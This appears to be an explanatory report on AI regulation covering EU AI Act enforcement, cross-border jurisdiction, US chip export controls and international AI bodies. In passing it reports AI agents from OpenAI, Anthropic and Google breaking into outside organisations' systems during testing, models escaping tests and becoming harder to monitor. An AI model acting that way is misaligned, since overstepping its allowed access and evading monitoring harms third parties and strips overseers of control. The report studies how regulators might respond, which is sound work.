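The European Commission treats a model as general-purpose if it can generate language and its training took more than 10²³ computing operations. The AI Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold, although the Commission is reviewing the EU figure. Providers of models with systemic risk must assess and reduce risks of large-scale harm, including cyberattacks and loss of human control.

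Member states had until 2 August 2025 to name their authorities, and some were very late. This was one reason the European Union postponed the high-risk rules. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), dated 3 August, notes that enforcement depends on states naming authorities "properly" and giving them enough resources, but does not say how many of the 27 had done so. Bans on manipulative AI and duties to label deepfakes are already in force, but in a state without a working authority, nobody enforces them against companies selling most kinds of AI system.

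### What the Digital Omnibus changed

The July 2026 amendment, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved some supervision to Brussels. In April, the Council of the EU (2026), which represents national governments, still listed this issue among five political topics to settle with the Parliament.

The original Act let the AI Office supervise an AI system if the same company had made both the system and the general-purpose model inside it. The amendment made that power exclusive and extended it to cases where the system and model come from different companies in the same group. It also put the AI Office in charge of supervising AI systems built into very large online platforms and search engines, which the Commission already supervises under another law. The AI Office therefore supervises OpenAI's own chatbot, while a national authority supervises a travel agency's chatbot built on the same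 model.

National authorities still supervise AI in regulated products such as medical devices, in critical infrastructure and in the courts, as well as certain systems provided by police forces, border authorities and financial institutions. The AI Office must notify a country's national authority before restricting or recalling a system on that country's market.

AI Office inspectors can enter a company's premises in the EU, copy its records and question its staff about them. If national law requires a judge's permission, the judge may check that the inspection is not arbitrary or excessive, but may not decide whether it is necessary. Only the Court of Justice can review whether the AI Office's decision was lawful.

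The amendment also changed the timetable.

| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's powers over general-purpose models (unchanged) |
| 2 December 2026 | A ban on AI systems that make sexual images of real people without consent, or child sexual abuse material; marking of AI-generated content by systems already on sale |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for listed uses, such as hiring |
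| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for AI in regulated products |
| 2 August 2030 | High-risk rules for older systems intended for public authorities |

The delays do not affect frontier developers much, since the date for supervising their models stayed the same.

### What the Commission can do to a model

The Commission can first ask a provider for documents and information. If the answers are not enough, or if it suspects a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself. The law firm Sorainen (2026) reports that on 20 July the Commission adopted detailed rules for these evaluations, covering access through APIs, the connections that let other software use a model. The Commission can then require the provider to comply or to reduce the risk. As a last resort, it can restrict the model, withdraw it or recall it from the EU market.

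Under Article 101, as the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) explains, the Commission can also fine a provider up to 3% of its yearly turnover worldwide, or up to €15 million if that is more. These fines apply to a provider that intentionally or negligently breaks its duties, fails to answer a request, refuses access for an evaluation or disobeys an order.

The Commission can test models and halt their release, but it does not license them. A provider must tell the Commission when it knows it is developing one of the most advanced models, but it can release the model without waiting for approval. Whether the Commission can stop a release therefore depends on how quickly it can find a problem.

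The European Commission describes "technical compliance dialogues" with providers as the AI Office's "first tool of choice". These dialogues require few resources and can reveal things that a formal letter would not. But a provider has more reason to be candid if it believes a dialogue can lead to an order, and so far the Commission has not publicly issued any.

### The first information requests

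The AI Office sent its first formal requests to model providers on 24 August, three weeks after it gained its powers, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The Commission confirmed on 1 September that more than 30 companies had received them, but it did not name the companies. Its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said the questions mostly concerned safety and copyright, according to an AFP report published in The Star as *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026).

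On 11 September Regnier told reporters that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, notes that the Commission had not previously publicly raised a recall in connection with particular incidents.

In October the Commission sent separate requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about their agents' attacks on outside organisations, dpa-AFX reported in *KI-Angriffe* (2026). It asked how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor, according to Uuk's summary in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026).

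Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or in January. A spokesperson would say only that the Commission was assessing the companies' replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

The legal difficulty is the Act's exemption for research and testing before a model reaches the market. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) questions whether the Act covers models that escape during testing. Bloomberg's sources suggested that the Commission might treat the incidents as failures to assess risk during internal research. Article 55 supports this argument because it requires providers of systemic-risk models to assess risks that stem from a model's "development" as well as from its sale and use. The companies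 can answer that a duty under the Act cannot cover an activity that the Act excludes. I think the Commission's argument is stronger for models already on sale in the EU than for OpenAI's internal model.

In November several civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell urged EU leaders to use every measure available, from evaluations to fines and removal from the market. Their letter, which Uuk also summarises, adds that the strictest duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. It asks the EU to build the capacity to check claims such as how much computing a company used. Building this capacity seems more urgent than the call for fines, because the AI Office will find it hard to prove a claim false if it cannot check it.

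### The case for supervision from Brussels

Few people can evaluate a frontier model, and technology companies pay them very well. If a proper evaluation takes ten specialists, one central office would need ten, while 27 national offices would need 270. With 27 offices, the developer would also have to host 27 evaluations of the same model.

The AI Office still has few specialists of its own. Before its powers took effect, 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Pisonero Hernández, a journalist at Agence Europe. The office had more than 30 companies to question, so it had little more than one safety employee per company, though some of the questions were about copyright. In July the Commission responded to the summer's incidents with a new team of 38, according to the Associated Press report *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* (McNeil, 2026). The think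 tank Pour Demain has recommended at least 160 people for supervising models by 2030, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. Under the amended Act, the office is to receive "adequate resources", but the amount depends on the EU's budget process.

The second argument is that national authorities may apply the same rule differently, or be lenient with a large local employer. The EU's data protection law offers some evidence. The lead regulator for a company is the authority in the country where it has its main European base, which for Meta is Ireland. In 2023 the Irish authority proposed to stop Meta sending Europeans' data to the United States, without fining it. The other national authorities overruled Ireland, and Meta was fined €1.2 billion.

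That case can also be used to defend national supervision, since national authorities corrected the mistake together. But the AI Board has no comparable power to overrule one of its members. Relying on a single supervisor also has a weakness, because no national authority can step in if the AI Office misses a danger in a model. The Scientific Panel can send the office a formal alert, but this helps only if the panel has seen the evidence.

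### The case for national supervision

National authorities are closer to the people AI systems affect. A rejected job applicant in Lisbon can complain in Portuguese to officials who know Portuguese employment practice, and a medicines regulator knows more about hospitals than a model evaluator does. This is a strong argument for national oversight of AI systems in daily use, if the authority exists and has staff. It is much weaker for oversight of models, because a model's ability to write malware is the same in every member state.

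The other argument concerns politics. The AI Office is a department of the Commission, which also negotiates trade agreements and promotes European AI. In September 2025 the Commission reportedly held back a fine on Google for several days while waiting for the United States to lower tariffs on European cars. It then fined Google €2.95 billion, so the pressure affected the timing more than the outcome. The Commission now faces a similar conflict over AI. According to Uuk's summary of a *Financial Times* report, it is trying to win American support for a global AI agreement while gathering information about incidents at American laboratories.

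The Act requires national authorities to act independently and impartially, but their governments also want investment and may underfund them. An independent EU agency might suit frontier models better than either arrangement. However, the *Meroni* line of cases bars the EU from giving such an agency broad discretion to make policy, and deciding when a risk justifies removing a model comes close to that. A smaller reform would require the AI Office to publish its reasons when it declines to investigate. At present, if it refuses a national authority's request to act against an AI system, it must explain the refusal to that authority but not to the public.

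Together, these arguments roughly support the Act's division, in which the Union supervises models and national authorities supervise most uses. The hardest cases arise when a fault in a model causes harm through someone else's tool.

### A hiring tool that discriminates in one country

Suppose that in spring 2028 employers in Portugal start using a new tool that ranks job applicants. A Dutch company with an annual turnover of €20 million built it on a general-purpose model from an American developer with a turnover of €40 billion. The tool gives lower scores to women who have taken maternity leave, but only when their CVs are written in Portuguese.

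The Portuguese market surveillance authority acts on the tool. Hiring is on the Act's high-risk list, so the Dutch company should have tested for bias. The authority can order the company to fix the tool or withdraw it from Portugal. If the fault might affect other countries, the authority must inform them and the Commission. If nobody objects to its measures within three months, the other countries' authorities have to take similar ones. The same Portuguese authority supervises the employers. Portugal's equality body can ask it for the tool's documentation. The rejected applicants can seek compensation under discrimination law, since the AI Act does not provide for any.

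Only the AI Office can act on the model. The Act applies to the American developer because it supplies the model in the EU, but a biased result in another company's tool does not by itself mean that the developer broke the law. The AI Office would need to find that the developer breached one of its duties as a model provider, for example by giving the Dutch company misleading information about the model's limits. The Dutch company can complain to the AI Office about such a breach through a channel described in the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026). If the Portuguese authority cannot finish its own investigation without information about the model, it can ask the AI Office, which has 30 days to supply what it considers relevant.

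The developer's maximum fine is €1.2 billion, because 3% of its €40 billion turnover is more than €15 million. The €15 million figure matters only for model providers with a turnover below €500 million. Small companies face the lower of the two limits instead of the higher, so the Dutch company's maximum is €600,000, which is 3% of its turnover. The Digital Omnibus extended this relief to somewhat larger firms. The developer's maximum is 2,000 times as high, although the Dutch company is more likely to have broken the law.

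If the Dutch company had put the same tool on the market before 2 December 2027 and had not intended it for public authorities, the high-risk rules would apply only once the tool's design changed significantly. Until then, the applicants would have to rely on discrimination and data protection law.

Supervision of the tool would also move to the AI Office if the American developer bought the Dutch company, because the two would then belong to the same group. This would happen even if the tool's code stayed the same. The AI Office could then fine the developer over the tool itself. It could also add daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover, or about €5.5 million a day; Article 101 does not provide for such penalties for models. The Portuguese authority would still supervise the employers, but to get the tool corrected it would have to send a reasoned request to Brussels and wait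 up to four months to learn whether the AI Office would act.

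## Where national law ends: models that cross borders

The EU can fine an American developer, but its inspectors cannot search the developer's San Francisco headquarters without US consent. International lawyers divide a state's jurisdiction into the powers to make rules, to judge cases, and to enforce the result by arresting people, searching buildings or seizing property. A state may often make rules about conduct abroad, and its courts may sometimes judge that conduct, but its officials may not enforce those rules or judgments on another state's territory without that state's consent.

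The leading case began in 1926, when a French steamer, the *Lotus*, hit a Turkish ship on the high seas and eight people died. Turkey prosecuted the French officer on watch, and the Permanent Court of International Justice held that international law did not forbid this. But Turkey could try him only because the *Lotus* had sailed on to Constantinople. If the ship had gone home to Marseille, Turkey could not have arrested him, even though its law would have been the same.

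The same limit applies today to Clearview AI, an American company that built a facial recognition database from photos on the web. Between 2022 and 2024, the data protection authorities of Italy, Greece, France and the Netherlands fined it about €96 million in total. Clearview has no office in the EU, called the Dutch fine unenforceable, and had apparently paid nothing by late 2025. American courts will often enforce a foreign judgment that compensates a private person, but they generally refuse to collect a foreign government's fines. European regulators have more power over OpenAI and Anthropic, because both companies have offices in Europe and could lose customers there.

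### Grounds for making rules

A state needs some recognised connection to the conduct it wants to regulate.

| Ground | The state may regulate | AI example |
|---|---|---|
| Territory | What happens inside its borders | France sets rules for a hospital in Lyon that uses an American model |
| Nationality | Its own citizens and companies, even abroad | Australia punishes an Australian who uses a model in Thailand to make child abuse images |
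| Effects | Conduct abroad that does substantial harm at home | Brazil prosecutes a foreign gang that clones voices to defraud Brazilian pensioners |
| Protection of the state | Foreigners' attacks on its security or basic functions | Poland prosecutes a foreigner abroad who uses an agent to break into its military networks |

Effects are the most disputed ground for jurisdiction, because almost anything online has some effect everywhere. EU competition law therefore requires the effect to be foreseeable, immediate and substantial. Several states can also have a good claim over the same conduct, and no general rule determines whose claim comes first.

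### The reach of the EU AI Act

Under the amended text of *Article 2* on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the EU AI Act applies to companies in three main cases. It covers providers based anywhere that place an AI system or general-purpose model on the EU market, or put a system into service there. It also covers deployers located in the EU, and providers and deployers elsewhere if the output of their AI system "is used in the Union".

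The AI Act's rule on output stops companies from escaping the law by moving a system offshore. In an example from *AI Act for the Working Programmer* (2024), a European company hires a recruitment firm outside the EU, and the firm's AI system must comply. But a developer has to predict whether anyone will use its system's results in Europe.

Suppose a lender in Lagos scores a borrower with a local company's software and later sells the loan to a German bank, which relies on the score. Article 2 seems to cover the Nigerian developer, which knew nothing of the sale. But *The EU AI Act's extra-territorial scope, part 2* (2024) points out that a recital refers to output "intended to be used" in the EU, which would probably exempt the developer. The recital's wording is more sensible, since a company can hardly follow rules it has no reason to think apply, but EU courts use recitals to interpret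 an article, not to contradict it. Okoro and Radeljić (2026), in *The EU AI Act Beyond Europe*, list the meaning of "used" among the questions that still need careful interpretation.

They also describe how the Act's requirements spread by contract. European customers ask suppliers in countries such as Kenya and Egypt for audit rights, incident notices and evidence of testing, even where the Act may not apply to the supplier. These contracts can be more effective than a regulator, because a bank in Frankfurt can drop a supplier in Nairobi much faster than an authority could fine it.

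Providers outside the EU must appoint an authorised representative inside it for high-risk systems and for most general-purpose models. The representative keeps the technical documents, answers the authorities, and must resign if the provider breaks the rules. This gives officials someone to question in the EU, but the representative doesn't control the model.

The July 2026 amendment, in force since the 27th according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), did not change these three routes. But it postponed most high-risk duties, so for now the rule on output covers little beyond the Act's bans and transparency duties.

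### The reach of American chip controls

The United States applies its law abroad mainly by controlling goods. Under its foreign direct product rule, a chip made outside the country falls under American export law if certain American technology, software or equipment was used to make it. A chip made in Taiwan for a British designer may therefore need an American licence before it can be shipped to Malaysia.

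On 19 November 2026 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) extended the controls to chips that foreign customers use remotely. BIS (2026) said the aim was to stop companies from getting around existing limits by renting computing power in third countries. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an exporter anywhere in the world needs a licence if it knows that the chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. The threshold equals about 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips, a 2022 model. Data centres that already serve such customers have until mid-February 2027 to get a licence.

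BIS had confirmed in May that it also requires licences for direct sales to subsidiaries of Chinese companies wherever they are, according to Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026). The United States bases its jurisdiction on the protection of its security and the American origin of the technology. It cannot rely on nationality, which lets a state regulate its own companies, because these are China's. Other governments have long disputed that the origin of a technology gives a state jurisdiction over its sale abroad. When the Reagan administration tried in 1982 to stop European firms from supplying a Soviet gas pipeline with equipment based on American technology, the European Community called the order contrary to international law, and Washington withdrew it within months.

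The chip rule is easier to enforce than most laws that apply abroad, because few companies make advanced chips and buyers always need more. A data centre that ignores the deadline may "face future export restrictions". But American agents cannot inspect a building in Singapore without permission. EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026) reports that members of Congress are examining whether officials mishandled an investigation into the diversion of chips there.

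### American objections to EU rules

The United States has attacked the reach of European law while extending the reach of its own. In June 2026 President Trump threatened a 100% tariff on EU countries planning new taxes on digital services, according to Law360's *Trump Threatens 100% Tariff For EU Nations Planning DSTs*. In July, *US lawmakers press Trump to open trade probe into EU tech rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that members of Congress wanted an investigation of the Digital Markets Act and the Digital Services Act, which regulate dominant platforms and online content. Three days later Trump announced an investigation into EU trade practices and complained of unfair fines on American technology companies, according to CBS News' *Trump says U.S. will investigate EU trade practices*. Those fines came from laws other than the AI Act, but a large fine on OpenAI or Anthropic would probably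 draw the same response.

A state may set conditions for selling on its own territory, so the objection that Europe has no right to regulate American companies is weak. The complaint about discrimination is stronger. EU digital rules apply on the same terms to companies from every country, but the largest companies are mostly American, so American companies bear most of the cost. The November chip rule, however, discriminates openly, since a supplier now needs a licence to sell advanced chips to a Brazilian company in São Paulo but generally not to an American company in the same city.

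### The Brussels effect

The legal scholar Anu Bradford coined the term "Brussels effect" for the way EU rules spread abroad without a treaty. A company that wants to sell in Europe's large market follows the EU's strict rules there, and then follows them everywhere if making a separate product for other markets would cost more. *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) distinguishes this *de facto* effect on companies from a *de jure* effect, in which other countries pass similar laws.

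Some invented numbers show when the *de facto* effect should occur. Suppose a developer earns $1 billion a year in Europe.

- A rule about training costs $50 million a year to follow, and training a second model for other markets would cost $500 million. The developer trains one model, and everyone gets the version that meets European rules.
- A ban on software that reads employees' emotions would cost $300 million in lost sales if the developer applied it worldwide. Switching the feature off for European accounts costs $5 million, so the ban stays in Europe.
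- If the developer earned only $30 million in Europe, it would do better to leave than to follow the rule about training.

The effect should therefore be strongest for duties that concern the model itself, such as testing for dangerous abilities, and weakest for bans on particular uses.

The evidence that EU rules shape AI governance elsewhere is mixed so far. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models in 2025, and the testing it requires covers models that they sell worldwide. But they had already promised some of this testing at home, so it is hard to tell how much the code added. Meta refused to sign. South Korea's AI law, in force since January 2026, sets special duties for "high-impact" systems and requires some foreign companies to appoint a local representative, much as the EU does. Colorado's 2024 law also resembled the EU's, but the state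 replaced it before it took effect.

Two of the 2022 forecast's predictions have held up poorly. The first was that international standards might spread the Act's high-risk requirements abroad, but the main international standard did not match the Act. The second was that multinational companies already following EU rules would lobby for similar laws elsewhere. In the United States, much of the industry has instead lobbied to displace state laws. The Brussels effect remains plausible for frontier models, but it is not a reliable way to spread the whole Act abroad.

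*Reclaiming Constitutional Authority of Algorithmic Power* (2025) objects that the Brussels effect produces "compliance without legitimacy". A company that follows a European rule may only be managing its risks, so its compliance doesn't prove that the rule is good or that people elsewhere accept it. The objection is fair, since a Kenyan who dislikes a European rule cannot vote for anyone who could change it, but it doesn't refute Bradford's account of how rules spread.

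### Withholding a product

A developer can also keep its product out of a region. In 2024 Meta withheld models that handle images as well as text from the EU and blamed an unpredictable regulatory environment. Its Llama 3.2 licence granted no rights to those models for people living in the EU or companies based there, although Europeans could still use products that others had built with them. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, if a developer clearly excludes the EU and another company builds the model into a product for sale there, the second company takes on the duties of the model's provider.

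Meta gave up little by leaving, because it was giving the models away. OpenAI would lose millions of paying customers, so a threat to leave would be less believable. Withdrawal also protects a region only from harm caused by local use, since criminals elsewhere can still use the model to attack a European hospital.

### A model that passes through four countries

Suppose a company trains a model in country A, and its subsidiary in country B publishes the weights. A man in country C strips out the safeguards and uses the model to write software that locks the computers of a hospital in country D, and three patients die.

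| State | What it may lawfully do | What it can achieve |
|---|---|---|
| A | Regulate the training and, because the company is its own, the decision to publish | Punish the company if it broke a law, and require tests of the next model |
| B | Order the subsidiary and the hosting site to remove the weights | Remove the original file, but not copies in other countries |
| C | Arrest the man and try him, or hand him over to D | Stop him, if it can find him and wants to |
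| D | Apply its criminal law to the man and its liability law to him and the company | Seize what either of them owns in D; otherwise it needs help from C or A |

D has the strongest claim but is the least able to enforce it. It can charge the man, but many states refuse to extradite their own citizens, and most require that the conduct be a crime in both countries. If C won't extradite him, D may have to wait until he travels, as Turkey had to wait for the *Lotus* to dock.

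The families could sue the company in D and ask A's courts to enforce the award, or sue in A from the start. Either way, the company would argue that the man's crime, rather than its decision to publish, caused the deaths. The families would have a stronger case if they could show that the company knew how easily users could remove the safeguards.

D could also try to keep the model out, but a file is harder to block than a service. In January 2025 Italy's data protection authority questioned the Chinese developer DeepSeek, which said it did not operate in Italy and was not subject to European law. The authority ordered it to stop processing Italians' data, and its app disappeared from Italian app stores, but anyone in Italy could still download the weights. The AI Act would not change this much. It generally treats publishing weights for download in the EU as placing a model on the market,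 and its open-source exemptions do not cover models with systemic risk. But an order to withdraw the model would not delete the copies people had already downloaded.

Only A and B can act before the weights are public, so D's safety depends on their laws. If most of the likely victims live outside A, A may see little reason to impose costly tests on a successful company. B may have attracted the subsidiary by not requiring such tests. A can make up for B's lack of rules by regulating what its own companies publish abroad, but the parent company may then move too.

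### The same model kept inside the company

Now suppose the company never releases the model and uses it only on its own premises in A. The weights stay in A, so the man in C can't download them. A's officials can inspect the model, limit its use or switch it off if A's law allows it. The other states have no product to ban and may not know the model exists.

Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the AI Act*, considers it an open question whether the Act covers internal use, but thinks that it often does. If a company's staff in Paris use the system, the company is arguably putting it into service "for own use in the Union". If the system runs outside the EU but sends its research to the Paris office, its output is arguably used in the EU. Under one of the Act's recitals, a model also counts as placed on the market once its provider builds it into a system and puts that system into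 service.

The same recital exempts a model used for "purely internal processes" that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. A model that helps to build the company's next commercial model would probably not qualify, so Pistillo's reading still holds. But each of his routes requires staff or output in the EU, so none works if both stay in A.

Other states can claim jurisdiction if a model does harm within their borders. In September 2026, Google said that a Gemini model had accessed three real companies' systems during a security test, according to *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026). If a model broke into the systems of a company in another country, that country could investigate because of the effects there.

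The AI Act exempts testing before release, but not "testing in real world conditions". A regulator might argue that a test loses the exemption once it reaches a real company's servers. That argument is rather strained, because the Act defines real-world testing as a deliberate trial of a system for its intended purpose, and these models got out by accident.

The EU can at least demand answers from companies that sell other models in Europe. In October, its AI Office questioned OpenAI and Anthropic after judging voluntary disclosures insufficient, according to a Euronews report summarised in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). A company with no business in D could ignore the same questions from D's government. D would then have to rely on whatever A's government chose to share. California's law, for example, does not require the state office that receives summaries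 of internal risks to warn a foreign government.

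## International bodies: what powers states could give them

States could close some of these gaps by treaty. They could promise to warn one another about dangerous models, or let an international body inspect the companies that build them. Such a body would have only the powers that states gave it, and normally only over states that had joined. Even the UN Security Council, which can order every UN member to impose sanctions, gets that power from a treaty those members agreed to.

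The powers below run from the one that asks least of states to the one that asks most.

| Power | What the body can do | Intergovernmental AI bodies that have it |
|---|---|---|
| Convene | Bring governments together to talk | The UN's Global Dialogue, among others |
| Assess | Publish findings about the science | The UN's scientific panel |
| Set standards | Write rules or tests for states to adopt | The Council of Europe, through a treaty not yet in force; China's new organisation, once it starts work |
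| Certify | Declare that a state or company meets the rules | None |
| Inspect | Enter sites, examine models, question staff | None |
| Sanction | Impose a cost for breaking the rules | None |

The EU can already inspect and fine AI companies, but it is a special case because its members have given it the power to make law.

### The bodies that exist

In August 2025, the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI and a yearly Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel's 40 members serve in a personal capacity and assess existing research. The panel, which later examined the OpenAI incident, has no right to demand data from companies. It released its preliminary report on 1 July 2026. In a press release quoted in Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026), the panel warned that by the time policymakers have the clear evidence they need, it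 may be too late to act.

The panel can influence governments only if governments trust it. Tony Oweke, who negotiated on AI for a bloc of 134 developing countries, argues in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that scientists need freedom from political influence and that governments need assessments that consider political realities. Both concerns came up when the Assembly appointed the members in February 2026. Ukraine objected that the Russian nominee managed a leading state-owned bank, and Britain urged the panel to publish its working methods, according to UNRIC's *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* (2026).

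The first Global Dialogue opened in Geneva on 6 July. It was a two-day meeting of governments, technology companies, academics and civil society (Global Issues, *Global push for AI governance amid warnings of ‘catastrophic harm’*, 2026). The co-chairs, El Salvador and Estonia, can summarise what participants said but cannot bind anyone. Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law, writes that neither the panel nor the Dialogue can produce binding rules, and that the UN is not discussing an AI treaty.

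The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened the first binding international treaty on AI for signature in September 2024. So far 21 parties have signed, including the United States, Japan and Canada, according to the Council of Europe's *Framework Convention Marks Two Years* (2026). But a state that signs does not have to follow the treaty's rules until it ratifies the treaty and the treaty enters into force. The treaty needs five ratifications to enter into force, at least three of them from Council of Europe members, according to Wahl's *Anniversary of CoE's AI Convention*. In late October 2026, the Dutch government's treaty database listed only one, by the EU, under *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*. The EU is not a Council of Europe member, so its ratification does not count towards those three.

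The treaty would leave out much of what worries people about frontier models. It excludes national security and national defence. It also excludes research on systems not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law (European Commission, 2025). Opinio Juris' *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2024) calls the national security exemption "blanket" and notes that it applies whatever type of organisation does the work, so it would cover private contractors.

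States can also choose how to apply the treaty to companies. The EU has declared that it will do so through its AI Act, so ratification changed little for a developer selling there. Norway will apply the treaty's principles to companies directly, and Ukraine promises only "other appropriate measures". Members will report to a conference of the parties on their own compliance. The conference has no inspectors and cannot fine anyone.

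The network of national AI institutes, launched in November 2024, works without a treaty. Its ten founding members included the United States, Britain, the EU, Japan, Kenya and Singapore, but not China. It is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Members run joint tests and compare methods, which makes it easier for one country to rely on another's results. Membership does not give them the right to examine a company's model.

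China has started its own body, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), based in Shanghai. Twenty-nine countries signed its founding agreement on 16 July 2026, including Russia, Brazil, Serbia and ten African states (Stan, *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai*, 2026). Eight more signed at the end of the month, including Vietnam, Iran and Tanzania (Fudan University, *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives*, 2026). WAICO covers only civilian AI and is meant to widen access to it, coordinate members' rules and technical standards, and encourage open-source development. Magliveras lists no function that involves inspecting models or punishing members.

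WAICO needs only three ratifications to start. If its Council cannot reach consensus, it can decide by a two-thirds majority of the members voting, with a quorum of two-thirds of all members. In a three-member organisation, two members would make a quorum, and both would have to agree because two-thirds of two rounds up to two. Magliveras is right that two governments could then act in the name of a world organisation, but his worry that one vote could carry a decision is mistaken. WAICO may also take money from corporations if its Council approves, which is awkward for a body that coordinates the rules they follow.

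### What governments want

No existing body can inspect or punish, mainly because the two countries with the most advanced developers have not offered to submit to one.

The United States openly opposes global bodies. In February 2026 it forced a recorded vote on the UN panel's members and lost by 117 to 2, with only Paraguay on its side. Its representative called the panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". In September Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, wrote that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). He was commenting on a new US agreement with China to hold regular talks on AI and open a channel for reporting incidents. In November the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two countries would also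 use the talks to share testing methods (The Straits Times, 2026, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*). The United States therefore objects to large organisations with authority over it, but not to every arrangement with a rival.

China supports global institutions. Xi Jinping presented WAICO as an answer to the call of the Global South, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) describes the new body as independent and committed to the purposes of the UN Charter. At the UN, China asked the scientific panel to make capacity-building a core issue. These positions earn China goodwill and place few constraints on it, since none of the bodies it supports could inspect a Chinese laboratory.

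At the February vote, the EU welcomed the UN panel and stressed its independence in a statement that Australia, Canada, South Korea and others joined. The EU has a practical reason to want international rules. Companies in its market already follow strict ones, so European companies face less of a disadvantage as other countries adopt similar rules.

Uruguay, speaking for the main bloc of developing countries and China, asked for "comprehensive international frameworks" that guarantee those countries a fair part in shaping AI governance. Many of these states want access to the technology as much as protection from it, and some have joined rival projects. Georgia has signed both the Council of Europe treaty and the WAICO agreement. Kenya helped found the network of institutes and later signed the WAICO agreement.

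### Inspection on the nuclear model

In 2023 OpenAI's leaders wrote that the world would eventually need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) for superintelligence. For a country without nuclear weapons that has joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, IAEA inspection works like this:

1. The country declares its nuclear material and the sites that hold it.
2. Inspectors count the material, seal containers, install cameras and take samples. They try to notice if a "significant quantity" goes missing, which for plutonium is eight kilograms.
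3. If the accounts do not add up, the agency's head reports to a board of 35 states, which votes on whether the country has broken its agreement.
4. The board can refer the case to the Security Council, which can order sanctions unless one of its five permanent members vetoes them.

An AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency would count advanced chips instead of plutonium. Inspectors would check data centres' records for training runs above an agreed size, and might test the resulting models. A board of member states would decide whether someone had broken the rules.

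The IAEA makes it hard to divert nuclear material from declared sites, but it has had more trouble with secret programmes and slow political responses. Before 1991 it inspected Iraq's declared sites while Iraq secretly worked on enriching uranium. The IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement in September 2005, and the Security Council first imposed sanctions 15 months later. A frontier AI developer can train several new models in that time. North Korea announced that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

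Chips are also harder to use as a measure than plutonium. A bomb will always need several kilograms of material, but developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computation. A run of 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in California's law, would take about 29,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips 100 days at 40% of their top speed. Those chips would draw roughly 40 megawatts, which is hard to hide. If better methods reduced the computation needed for the same abilities by two-thirds each year, then after three years about 1,100 chips would be enough, and they would fit in an ordinary warehouse. Inspectors would have to keep lowering the threshold, which would bring in more and more businesses that pose no danger. Counting chips also doesn't control model weights that someone has already copied.

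The nuclear comparison is weakest on who gets inspected. The Non-Proliferation Treaty requires full inspections only of countries without nuclear weapons, and exempts the five it recognises as nuclear powers, which are also the permanent members of the Security Council. An AI inspectorate would mainly need to inspect American and Chinese companies, and if it referred breaches to the Security Council, either country could veto penalties against itself.

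### Certifying regulators on the aviation model

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), by Robert Trager and colleagues, proposes a body that would inspect governments instead of companies. It borrows from the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency that audits whether each country properly oversees its own airlines. ICAO can publicise serious failings, but it cannot ground aircraft and leaves penalties to other countries. In June 2015 ICAO flagged a serious safety concern about Thailand's oversight. That December the United States lowered Thailand's safety rating, which barred Thai airlines from opening new US routes.

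Under one proposal, an International AI Organization would examine a country's whole system for regulating civilian AI. Its auditors could check whether the national rules meet the international minimum, and whether the regulator has enough staff and uses its powers. The organisation would then grant or refuse a certificate. Member states would ban imports of goods whose supply chains use AI from uncertified countries, and could also refuse to sell those countries advanced chips.

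The main attraction is secrecy, since national officials would examine the models and foreign auditors would never need to see the weights. Each country could also choose its own regulator and penalties, as long as it met the common minimum.

But the United States would probably fail such an audit today, because it has no federal regulator with a general legal power to inspect frontier models. Few countries would enforce the ban, because doing without American AI would be far harder than doing without new flights from Bangkok. Customs officers would also find it harder to apply than a ban on flights, because they can see which airline has landed but can't tell whether a furniture maker designed a chair with an uncertified model.

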